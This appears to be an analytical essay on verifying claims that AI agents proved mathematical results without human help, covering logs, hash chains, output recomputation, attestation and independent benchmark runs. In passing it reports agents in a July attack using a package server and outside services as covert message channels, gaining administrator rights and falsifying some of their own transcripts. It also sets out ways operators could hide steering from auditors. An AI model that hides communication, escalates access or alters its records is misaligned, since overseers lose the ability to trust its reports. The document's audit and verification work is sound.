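To judge whether encouragement matters, we can ask if a timer could have sent it. A harness could reply "keep going" whenever the agent stops, up to some limit. If that would have worked as well, the person added only a rule that anyone could have written into the setup beforehand. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes a rule of this kind in Aletheia's harness. One part of the system checks each solution, and if the solution is critically flawed, another part starts again. This repeats until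 the checker accepts a solution or the system has made a set number of calls to the model. By contrast, a person who reads the work and encourages only the promising attempts uses judgement that a timer lacks.

The same words can count as setup or as steering, depending on when they are given. Anthropic says a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known conjecture about polynomials. If that was the opening prompt, the encouragement was part of the setup, and the run that followed could have been free of steering.

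How much the encouragement matters depends on the claim. It doesn't make Sumner the source of the new bound. But if Anthropic claimed that Claude produces such results whenever someone asks, the encouragement would matter a great deal, because a user who accepted the 650 failures would have had no result.

Sumner also didn't choose the theorem that Claude proved. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes Claude giving up on the hypothesis and turning to a related question. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, took this as evidence that AI can do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thought the result seemed to provide the "new real idea" that the problem had needed. These are expert judgements of the mathematics, but Scientific American's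 account of what Sumner did relies on Anthropic's post, as any account from outside the company must.

After the run, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, checked the paper and wrote a short version for experts, and a third employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a Lean proof. Claude had built on recent papers by four mathematicians and an older one by Enrico Bombieri. Any mathematician would have used the same literature, so this doesn't count as help with the run, but it's a good reason not to credit the result to a machine alone.

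### Managing 10,000 agents

OpenAI's staff contributed more in September, when the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that they can by showing that a fluid that starts smoothly, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time.

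According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September after staff heard rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Staff set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B each state that the equations never break down under certain conditions, while C and D state that they can. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups. Staff also assigned some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

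Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful insights with the others. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

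OpenAI's staff steered the agents heavily, but the mathematics they passed around came from the agents. The staff's role resembled that of a research director who decides which teams to fund and makes sure they read one another's reports. Staff also avoided giving some hints by spending more on computing. If the four versions had seemed equally likely to yield a solution, telling every agent to work on the right one would have given them two bits of information. OpenAI had agents work on all four instead, so nobody had to know in advance which would work.

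The rumor may have provided a method as well as a motive. It was about Alpöge and New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had both been working on related problems with several AI models. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about their progress and adopting their method. The method, called forcing, came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, denied the rumors about the proof's origins and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently by completely different means.

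News that somebody has solved a famous problem is useful because it suggests that working on it will be worthwhile. If the rumor had added that the solution used an outside force, it would have given one more bit of information, by pointing to versions C and D. OpenAI had agents on those versions anyway, so that hint alone would mostly have saved computing time. Details of how to construct the force would have helped far more. OpenAI denies seeing any of the pair's work before they released it.

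The company also thinks it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but concedes that it can't rule this out. Such help would have come through training, before the run, so even a complete transcript couldn't show whether it happened.

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University complains that such announcements come with "no information at all about how the result was achieved". That was too harsh, because OpenAI's post describes the workflow and the number of tokens, as one of Woit's readers pointed out. Another reader quotes Buckmaster's recollection that OpenAI had told him the model "had simply been given the problem statement". If Buckmaster remembers correctly, OpenAI's first account left out the easier problems, the reassigned agents and the shared insights,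 all of which it later described in public.

### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge was open about his part in the November proof. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his letter at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he had Claude and himself working on a way to combine two quite different ideas that were present in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting," he continues, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe." He adds that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

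Alpöge gives one example of what Claude did at that stage. The argument uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over primes of length *X*, it suggested √*X*, a choice he expects to astonish other mathematicians.

This is a different kind of help from Sumner's. Alpöge is an expert, and he chose the setting in which the proof would work. A researcher could easily spend years in the wrong one. The bit count doesn't work here, because neither the setting nor the √*X* chain was on a list of 100 options. The quoted passage also doesn't specify which of them first had the two ideas in the toy setting, so the letter supports a joint discovery but not a precise division of credit.

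In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to people on social media who think that AI solved the problem alone. He points to "extensive *human* guidance" from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and Alpöge's letter shows that he did guide Claude. Marcus also writes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone, but the letter can't show what would have happened without Alpöge.

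The August attempt is consistent with Marcus's view, but it can't show how much Alpöge's guidance contributed, because other things may also have changed before the successful run. In that attempt, a non-mathematician gave Claude the same problem with little more than encouragement, and Claude failed to prove the hypothesis. Three months later, with Alpöge's expert guidance, it succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say that the two runs used the same model, and the timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, between the two runs.

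### What each account rests on

| Result | What people did, by their own account | Public support for the account |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, OpenAI | Suggested strategies, asked for clarifications, chose among attempts | An appendix that simulates the prompts |
| First Proof, Google DeepMind | Pasted in the problems | Raw prompts and outputs |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Set the task, asked for another try, encouraged Claude | Phrases from the prompts and an explanation by Claude |
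| Navier–Stokes | Assigned problems, moved agents, shared insights | OpenAI's description of the workflow |
| Riemann hypothesis | Guided Claude to the right setting | Alpöge's letter and its timeline |

Of these accounts, DeepMind's has the best public support because outsiders can compare the claim with the prompts. Claude's explanation of the August result may help a mathematician follow the argument, but it is less useful here because a model's retelling doesn't establish what Sumner typed. Alpöge's letter is persuasive because he describes his own guidance and still gives Claude most of the credit for the final stage. Someone trying to exaggerate either side's contribution would be unlikely to do both.

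Critics have complained about missing records at both companies. One commenter on Woit's post claims that OpenAI had refused to share its prompts before. Another claims that Alpöge published no prompts or transcripts for several earlier results with Claude, including the one on the Jacobian conjecture. Neither commenter gives evidence. A missing transcript is weak evidence of hidden help, because mathematicians have never had to publish their notebooks and a lab may want to keep a successful prompting method from its competitors. But without a transcript, readers have to trust the published account of the human role.

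### Labels on the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which are now collected on a website. They have become a popular target for AI, and researchers have begun to label solutions by how much people contributed. Problem 728 shows how much a label can leave out. The problem is to find how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*!*b*! must divide *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

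*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". The next sentence describes the system as a combination of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof-writing system Aristotle, "operated by Kevin Barreto". "Operated" could mean that Barreto only pasted in the problem and carried the answer from one system to the other, or that he also chose which of several answers to carry or told the first system what was wrong with its last one.

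In the acknowledgements, Sothanaphan also thanks other people for their help with the written account, which translates a Lean proof that already existed. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, a forum user searched the literature, and the mathematician Terence Tao suggested further ideas and found more papers. Their help doesn't contradict the word "autonomously", as long as it refers to the proof and not the paper. Sothanaphan also credits Barreto with having "produced the original proofs". The proof is thus credited to an AI system in the abstract and to a person in the acknowledgements, and both are normal ways to describe a proof that someone produced by running a program.

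The label also doesn't measure originality. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who later extended his own method to reach similar results. Modified versions of the argument also settled problems 729 and 401, so a tally of solved problems would count what is largely one idea three times.

*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* sorts six research papers involving Aletheia by how much of the work the agent did. The agent did essentially all the work in two papers, people and the agent both contributed significantly to two others, and people did most of the work in the last two. The agent therefore worked essentially alone on a third of the papers, but counting theorems instead could give quite a different share, since one of the papers contains four new solutions to Erdős problems.

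Jiang and colleagues warn that such records support different claims. They note that a study of AI work on the Erdős problems separates contributions that involve existing literature from other kinds of progress. An agent that finds a forgotten solution in an old journal has done something useful, and may have done it unaided, but it hasn't proved a new theorem. Jiang and colleagues also decline to calculate a success rate for the field from the cases they collected. People usually publish the problems that an AI solved, so even a carefully labelled list of solutions omits the runs in which the agent made no progress or a person gave up on prompting it.

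## What logs and sandbox disclosures can prove

A transcript can prove that a person steered an agent much more easily than it can prove that nobody did. Anthropic quoted two messages that staff sent during the Fermat run, which is enough to show that people set priorities while the agents worked. A transcript with no such messages would not prove that the agents worked unaided, because someone could have deleted the messages or helped through a channel the transcript didn't cover. To rule out steering, a record has to cover every channel through which a person could have reached the agents.

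Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of this asymmetry. The example is an agent that sends emails without the human approval its owner promised, but the argument also applies to steering. Two histories of a run can produce the same log: one in which nobody helps the agent, and one in which an employee supplies a hint that the company leaves out of the log. Any rule based only on the log must give both the same verdict, so "no steering" would be wrong for one of them. Zhao therefore classifies claims as contradicted, supported or undecidable. To support a claim, an auditor needs records that the company under scrutiny didn't write and that would have shown a violation.

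Zhao also asks companies to define the terms of a claim before anyone looks at the evidence. "No human intervention" is too vague to check. To make it checkable, a company would state which messages count as intervention, which runs and dates the claim covers, which records would confirm or refute it, and who writes those records.

### What a useful record holds

| Item | What it helps to settle |
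|---|---|
| Every input, with its source | Whether an idea came from a person, a file, a tool or another agent |
| Tool results | What the agent had learned before it changed course |
| The time of each action | Whether a change of course followed a staff login or a message sent elsewhere |
| Restarts | Whether someone corrected the agent between attempts, and what the record lost |
| Exact versions of the model and harness | Whether outsiders can repeat or recompute the run |
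| Failed runs | Whether the published run was typical or the best of 50 |

Ordinary agent software doesn't keep such a record that outsiders can check. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks for building and running agents. In all of them, only the harness writes the record, so outsiders have to trust it. A harness can leave things out even when nobody means to deceive. The popular harness SWE-agent, for example, can handle only a single tool call in each reply. If a reply contains three, SWE-agent rejects it and asks the model for just one, then saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs had such gaps, and all 19 records looked complete.

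Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but only from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. A lab's research agent may also not count as high-risk.

### What could reach the sandbox

A log covers only the channels its designers thought of. A sandbox disclosure lists everything that could affect the run: the files the agent started with, the networks it could use, any storage it shared, the other agents that could send it messages, and the staff accounts with access. For each item, readers need to know who could write to it during the run and who recorded the changes.

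A system built for another purpose can still carry messages. OpenAI's package server was meant to supply software, and a list of communication channels drawn up before the Hugging Face attack would probably have omitted it, but the agents used it as a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also passed messages through other parts of the server, and exchanged files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. A person could have used any of these routes too.

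A hint that arrives this way doesn't have to look like a message from a person. Suppose an agent is stuck on a proof and keeps its notes in a shared folder. An employee uses a staff account to add the line "Lemma 12 follows by induction on the degree" to the notes. Ten minutes later the agent rereads them and proves the lemma. The transcript accurately records the command to read the file and the file's contents, but a reader would assume that the agent had written the line itself. To catch this, an investigator needs a history of every change to the folder, including the account that made it.

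Tool results can carry help in the same way. Someone who controls an agent's search tool could move a useful page to the top of the results, or add a helpful sentence to an error message. Dai and colleagues tested a related deception by changing the output of failing software tests to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The record then matched what the model had received, and an AI examiner who had both was misled. A separate log of exit codes, the numbers that programs return to signal success or failure, exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without the deception. An added hint would be harder to catch, because adding a sentence to a genuine result doesn't change the exit code.

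### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log is built so that later changes to it can be detected. Most designs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value.

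In a toy version with three entries, each entry has a number, and its fingerprint is the remainder when 7 × (previous fingerprint) + (entry number) is divided by 97. The first entry uses 1 as the previous fingerprint. After the run, the company replaces the employee's hint with a harmless "Keep going", whose number is 41.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
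| Task: "Prove Lemma 12" | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19, remainder 19 | 19 |
| Employee: "Try induction" | 35 | 7 × 19 + 35 = 168, remainder 71 | 7 × 19 + 41 = 174, remainder 77 |
| Agent: "Proof complete" | 20 | 7 × 71 + 20 = 517, remainder 32 | 7 × 77 + 20 = 559, remainder 74 |

Anyone who wrote down the final fingerprint, 32, can see that the edited log doesn't match. Deleting the hint would give 56, which doesn't match either. The toy function has only 97 possible values, so a forger could easily find a different entry that also gives 32. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a matching entry for those.

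A hash-chained log protects against tampering by the company only if someone outside the company holds a fingerprint of it. Otherwise the company can edit an entry, recompute the chain from that point and publish a log that still passes verification. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, states that a complete rewrite of its log can be detected only by comparing it with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. The company should release fingerprints throughout the run, because if it releases only one at the end, it could have altered the log at any time before then.

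Neither processing time nor secrecy is a good excuse for skipping hash-chained recording. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that it took 93 times as long as adding items to an unprotected list, but could still handle about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. At that speed, recording the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from the July attack would take less than half a second. The *aiAuthZ* design lets an operator erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain, and a lab could use the same idea to withhold trade secrets while still showing the time and source of every entry.

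However, a hash chain protects only what the company chose to record. If the harness never logs the employee's hint, the chain runs from the task to "Proof complete" and still ends in a valid 56. If the harness labels the hint as the agent's own thought, the chain preserves the false label. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging system, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. A company could also keep valid chains for 50 runs and publish only one, unless it had publicly registered the start of each run.

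Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain passed verification every time. They detected all 28 falsifications by comparing each record with a ledger that a separate program kept outside the harness. The ledger logged all traffic with the model, the programs run and the files changed.

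In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing the two records before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. Of 84 unaltered records, the check for invented material flagged none and the check for missing material flagged 15, all correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. As stored, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. These runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the figures may not hold for much longer ones, such as the 11-day Fermat run.

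The comparison also doesn't measure how well a ledger exposes steering, because it covers the agent's text, its tool calls and their results, but not the prompts that the harness sends to the model. A hint typed by an employee would appear in the ledger, since it has to reach the model somehow, but the ledger wouldn't show who wrote it. An auditor would have to read the prompts and ask where each one came from.

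### Recomputing the model's outputs

A company that wanted to pass off a person's work as the agent's could log it as model output. Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, so the proof does not cover this case. The assumption is sensible for a firm hiding a leaked email, but not for a lab exaggerating what its agent did. To test for invented output, a checker can rerun the model and see whether it produces the same words.

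At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds some random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

For token *i*, $\ell_i$ is the model's score, $g_i$ is the noise, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines all the random values. Anyone who has the model, the preceding text, the settings and the seed can work out which token should come next.

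Suppose that *T* is 1 and there are three candidate words. "Induction" scores 2.0 with noise of 0.3, for a total of 2.3. "Contradiction" gets 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, and "symmetry" gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The model should write "contradiction", which has the highest total. If the transcript has "symmetry" instead, the gap of 2.2 suggests that the word was not produced by this model with this seed and this preceding text.

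In practice, an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Computers round their results, and the rounding can differ when chips add the same numbers in a different order. That small difference can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct computation may therefore not match bit for bit on another chip. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same input, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes controlling the hardware and software tightly enough to make honest reruns identical.

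Karvonen and colleagues instead measure the gaps and average them over many tokens. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a cheaper, compressed copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and it usually detected a wrong seed within 100 to 500. Subtler changes were harder to detect when the original run and the check used different chips. For one model, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. The company does no extra work during the run, and the checker can process a finished text several times faster than a model can write it.

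Recomputation is good evidence against a hidden operator, because a person would be very unlikely to write exactly the tokens the seed determines. It should also expose some deleted hints, because a model's choices depend on everything it has read. If the company cuts a hint from the transcript, a replay should stop matching where the hint made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed models, wrong settings and simulated bugs rather than doctored transcripts, so their error rates don't apply here.

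Replaying the run would not expose a hint that remains in the transcript under a false label. If an employee wrote "Lemma 12 follows by induction on the degree" and the transcript attributes it to the agent's notes, the replay still matches, because the model did read that line and did write what came next. A company could also try many seeds and publish the run in which the model happened to have the right idea. To prevent that, it has to commit to the seed before the run. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) also uses a committed seed, but to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out through its answers.

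Some substitutes for a full recomputation prove less or take far longer. A company might offer compact fingerprints of the model's internal state as it processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, feed it through the model and record perfect fingerprints, so the fingerprints would not expose a hidden operator. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, are much stronger. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a small model, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 61 days.

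All of this requires access to the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack didn't have it, so they couldn't recompute anything OpenAI's internal model wrote. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, so a later check is possible in principle if OpenAI also kept the seeds and settings.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation can supplement logs of what happened during a run by limiting what could have happened. It is a signed statement from protected hardware about which code is running on it, so a checker can confirm remotely that the code is a specific, unmodified program. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the hardware as an isolated area of a processor that protects both the code and its data while the code runs.

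For an autonomy claim, the attested program could be a harness that gives staff no way to message the agent. The lab would not have to reveal everything about its agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a scheme in which a public program surrounds a private agent and handles all its input and output. For each response, the hardware signs a statement that includes a hash of the user's input and the agent's answer, so nobody can later attach the statement to a different answer.

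In the best-known attempt to prove an agent's independence this way, developers gave an AI agent called TEE_HEE sole control of its own account on the social network X, according to Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* dates the launch to 29 October 2024. At the time, the people behind popular AI accounts held the passwords and could post whatever they liked. The operator of one, Truth Terminal, copied the AI's words into X by hand, so followers had to trust that nobody edited them.

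To lock themselves out, the developers gave the protected program the passwords to an email account and the X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery option, then replaced both passwords with new ones it generated inside the protected hardware. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions from the X account. The hardware then signed a statement containing a hash of the software and the name of the account. Anyone who read the public source code, rebuilt the software and got the same hash could conclude that this program, not its developers, controlled the account.

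Nous Research disclosed most of the experiment's limits. The model ran elsewhere, and the developers trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI models, to return its genuine answers. The program released the passwords to the developers after seven days, and they could shut down the machine at any time. Three of the links needed for checking the software still read "TODO" in the published post. The attestation also didn't cover where the agent's ideas came from, since people had written the code and instructions it ran.

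The lack of such an attestation leaves open whether an AI acts on its own, because an operator who holds the password may never use it. The post's conclusion that an AI without one is "just a sophisticated puppet" is therefore too strong.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) offers a way to reduce the reliance on OpenRouter through web proofs, which build on the encryption of ordinary web traffic to show that a particular server sent a particular reply. The agent's host then can't change the model's answer unnoticed when passing it on. According to the paper, the host might still influence the agent in subtler ways, for example by manipulating the timing of what it receives. No attestation stops a person from writing a hint on a web page that the agent will read.

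### The Hugging Face transcripts as a test

The transcripts that OpenAI gave to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack are the most closely examined records of any disputed run. They fall well short of the ideal, even though OpenAI cooperated and the investigators were experts.

OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted. Wijk and colleagues could check this only partially, against a copy of the agents' message board, which the package server had stored separately from the transcripts. But OpenAI also ran that server, and it made the copy on 20 July, after the agents had gained administrator rights over the server. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board but can't rule it out.

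The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by having an AI agent trace 100 random messages from the board. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them. For six others it identified only the likely author, mostly because the transcript had ended early or a restart had wiped part of it, and for one it found no author. One in 100 would correspond to about 630 untraceable messages among the roughly 63,000 on the board, but with a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from under 20 to over 3,000. Agents whose transcripts were missing probably wrote most of the untraceable messages, but a person's message would have looked the same in this test. The AI's instructions also told it to try again creatively whenever it failed, which may have made it too ready to name an author.

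The investigators concluded from the tracing that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A single hint sent at a random moment would have had somewhat less than a one in ten chance of falling in the missing part, but someone trying to hide a hint wouldn't have picked the moment at random. OpenAI later estimated that the first set of transcripts it supplied held only about 30% of the activity. An investigation that stopped there would have missed the rest, and nothing in the individual transcripts would have revealed that anything was missing.

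The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct within the limits on time and computing power. The investigators estimated them from times the agents happened to see, such as the date in a website's reply. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test favored the parts of transcripts where known times were plentiful. Checking whether an agent changed course just after an employee logged in would be possible with a 12-second error but not with a nine-hour one.

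The agents' own falsifications, which affected about 7% of the transcripts, were small in every case that the investigators noticed.

The AI agents that did most of the reading made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators also had AI search every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, including attempts to deceive people and to alter records. None of the twelve searches was for instructions from a person.

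Human readers might not have done much better. Dai and colleagues tested AI examiners on untouched records and on records with one careful alteration each. The examiner that was best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. Both groups read far shorter records than OpenAI's.

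By Zhao's strict rule, the claim that no employee ever steered these agents is undecidable, because no complete and independent record of the inputs exists. That doesn't make steering likely, since the transcripts and the message board show agents passing the choice of target to one another, and a person's direction of that choice would go unseen only if all signs of it fell within the gap of less than 10%.

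### Records kept by others

The most useful additional evidence comes from people who had no part in the run, such as the owner of an attacked system. Hugging Face first noticed the July attack through its own monitoring and reconstructed it from server logs that OpenAI could not have edited.

*Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, draws on other traces, more than 500 files that the attackers had left in public repositories. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. That adds expertise, but an adviser working for OpenAI is a weaker check than a record that OpenAI never controlled.

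Network operators can confirm when a run contacted the outside world and how much data it moved. Zhao gives the example of a mail gateway that every outgoing email has to pass through. In one scenario, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway's record lists four. Either the log is incomplete or somebody else used the agent's account, and the gateway's record alone isn't enough to tell which. From such outside records, a victim or a network operator can often establish that an agent acted, but rarely who gave it the idea.

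The company that hosts the model is in a better position, because everything an agent reads, including any hint, has to pass through the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. Anthropic could similarly see what GTG-1002's operators sent to Claude. If a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, the model provider's copies could show whether the start-up had cut a human message from a published transcript.

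This check is missing in the cases where it would help most. When a frontier lab tests an unreleased model, the lab is the developer, harness operator and host, so an outside copy of the inputs exists only if the lab arranges for one before the run, for example by sending all traffic to the model through a logging server that someone else controls.

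## What independent runs can prove

In an independent run, outsiders operate the agent and keep the logs, so they depend much less on the developer's records, and the developer's staff have few chances to help the agent unnoticed. How much a success proves about the original claim depends on what the outsiders ask the agent to do.

The most direct check is to repeat the original task. This works badly for a published proof, because the agent may find the answer online or have seen it in training. Someone other than the original researchers also has to run the repeat. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, and a more basic agent that resolved the same 9 but cost more to run on the hardest of them. The repeat shows that the results didn't depend on an elaborate harness. But the same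 project ran both agents, so the repeat wouldn't reassure anyone who suspected the researchers of helping.

Outsiders can also test the same ability on new tasks. If the agent succeeds, the original result can be explained without human help, although someone may still have helped.

Outsiders sometimes see similar behavior in a test they designed for another purpose. That can't confirm what happened in the original run, but it makes it less likely that only the company's own staff could have produced the behavior.

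### Ten problems on the organizers' machines

The mathematics challenge First Proof has produced the most carefully controlled independent runs of this kind. Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that nobody could independently check whether people had helped the AI systems in the first round, in February 2026. The organizers did all the testing themselves for the second round, whose results came out in June.

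The test used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but hadn't published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data, and not to work for AI companies between March and September. In April, several strong models were tested on the problems with a 30-minute limit and solved none of them.

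*First Proof Second Batch* allowed only systems built on models the public could use. Each system had to take all ten problems as a single input and return its answers within 24 hours, with no further interaction. The organizers started a fresh cloud machine for each system from their own Amazon account, copied the code and problems onto it and launched the run with their own script. The machine could contact outside services, because it needed to reach the models and download papers, but it accepted incoming connections only from the address of the person operating the test. When the run finished or the time ran out, the organizers collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down. They later published the answers, logs, code and referees' reports.

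Thirty specialists graded the answers, most of them during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each system's answers carried a random animal name so the referees didn't know which system they were judging. At least two referees read each answer. An answer passed if the editors, using the referees' reports, rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Output tokens | Running time | Cost |
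|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 18.9 million | 22.9 hours | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 20.1 million | 23.1 hours | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 0.5 million | 5.8 hours for nine problems | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.4 million | 7.8 hours | $1,014 |

The systems produced 39 answers instead of 40 because errors on OpenAI's servers prevented ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. Seventeen answers passed, covering 7 of the 10 problems. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, in metric geometry.

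In a table comparing the two rounds, the organizers describe the AI systems' autonomy as "Not verified" in February and "Near-guaranteed" in June. A small chance of human help remained in June because the machines could reach the internet. A team could have written its code to fetch a web page during the run and then put a hint on that page, but anyone can now search the published code and logs for such a trick.

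"Near-guaranteed" refers only to the absence of steering. People still did a great deal during setup. The ProofCouncil team asked mathematicians for practice problems, received 30 within days and used them to tune its system. OpenAI supplied a prompt telling the model to "work very hard" and not to return without a complete proof, and the organizers used it unchanged for all ten problems.

The rule of one attempt per problem also prevented companies from publishing the best of 50 runs. The organizers disclose one exception: ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry. But ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, a score of 5 out of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the true success rate.

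The June round couldn't confirm what companies had reported in February, because its rule about public models excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But its results make those reports easier to believe. Within four months, systems built on public models were solving about half of a new set of problems, with longer proofs, in runs the organizers controlled.

### The third round

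The organizers repeated the exercise in October with five systems, ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered nine correctly for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself answered seven for $36. Every problem had a correct answer from at least one system, though many answers had poor citations or were badly written.

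The referees scored correctness from -1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Submitting nothing scored zero, which was better than the negative score a wrong answer could get. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the other three systems' results. MerLean, an academic harness, answered four correctly. Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted five answers and got three right. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none right.

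*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) also describes a later test of its own harness, Ansatz, on the same ten problems. The developers ran Ansatz offline and removed the contributors' comments on how they had solved the problems. A second language model then compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. These precautions were sensible, but the developers were again running their own system, so readers have to trust them in a way they don't have to trust ProofCouncil's team.

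Anthropic and OpenAI have both made unrestricted donations to First Proof. The organizers say they don't use this money to pay the editors. Because the problems, answers and referees' reports are public, other mathematicians can check whether the grading was too generous.

### What happens on the company's servers

The organizers controlled the harness but not the closed models. Whenever a harness used GPT-5.5 Pro, it sent a request to OpenAI's servers, and the organizers couldn't see how those servers produced the reply. The entrants had also supplied the API keys, which identify a customer's account. A model company could therefore have recognized the test's requests, much as Nate's workers allegedly knew which orders came from potential investors.

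The speed of the output limits what a person could have done. Suppose a system produces 2 million tokens in 24 hours:

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{24 \times 60 \times 60} \approx 23 \text{ tokens per second}$$

A typist working at 60 words a minute produces about 1.3 tokens a second, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. It would take about 18 such typists, working without a break, to keep up with 23 tokens a second. ProofCouncil's actual output in June was ten times that, about 230 tokens a second. ChatGPT produced about 20 a second over the nine problems with recorded times.

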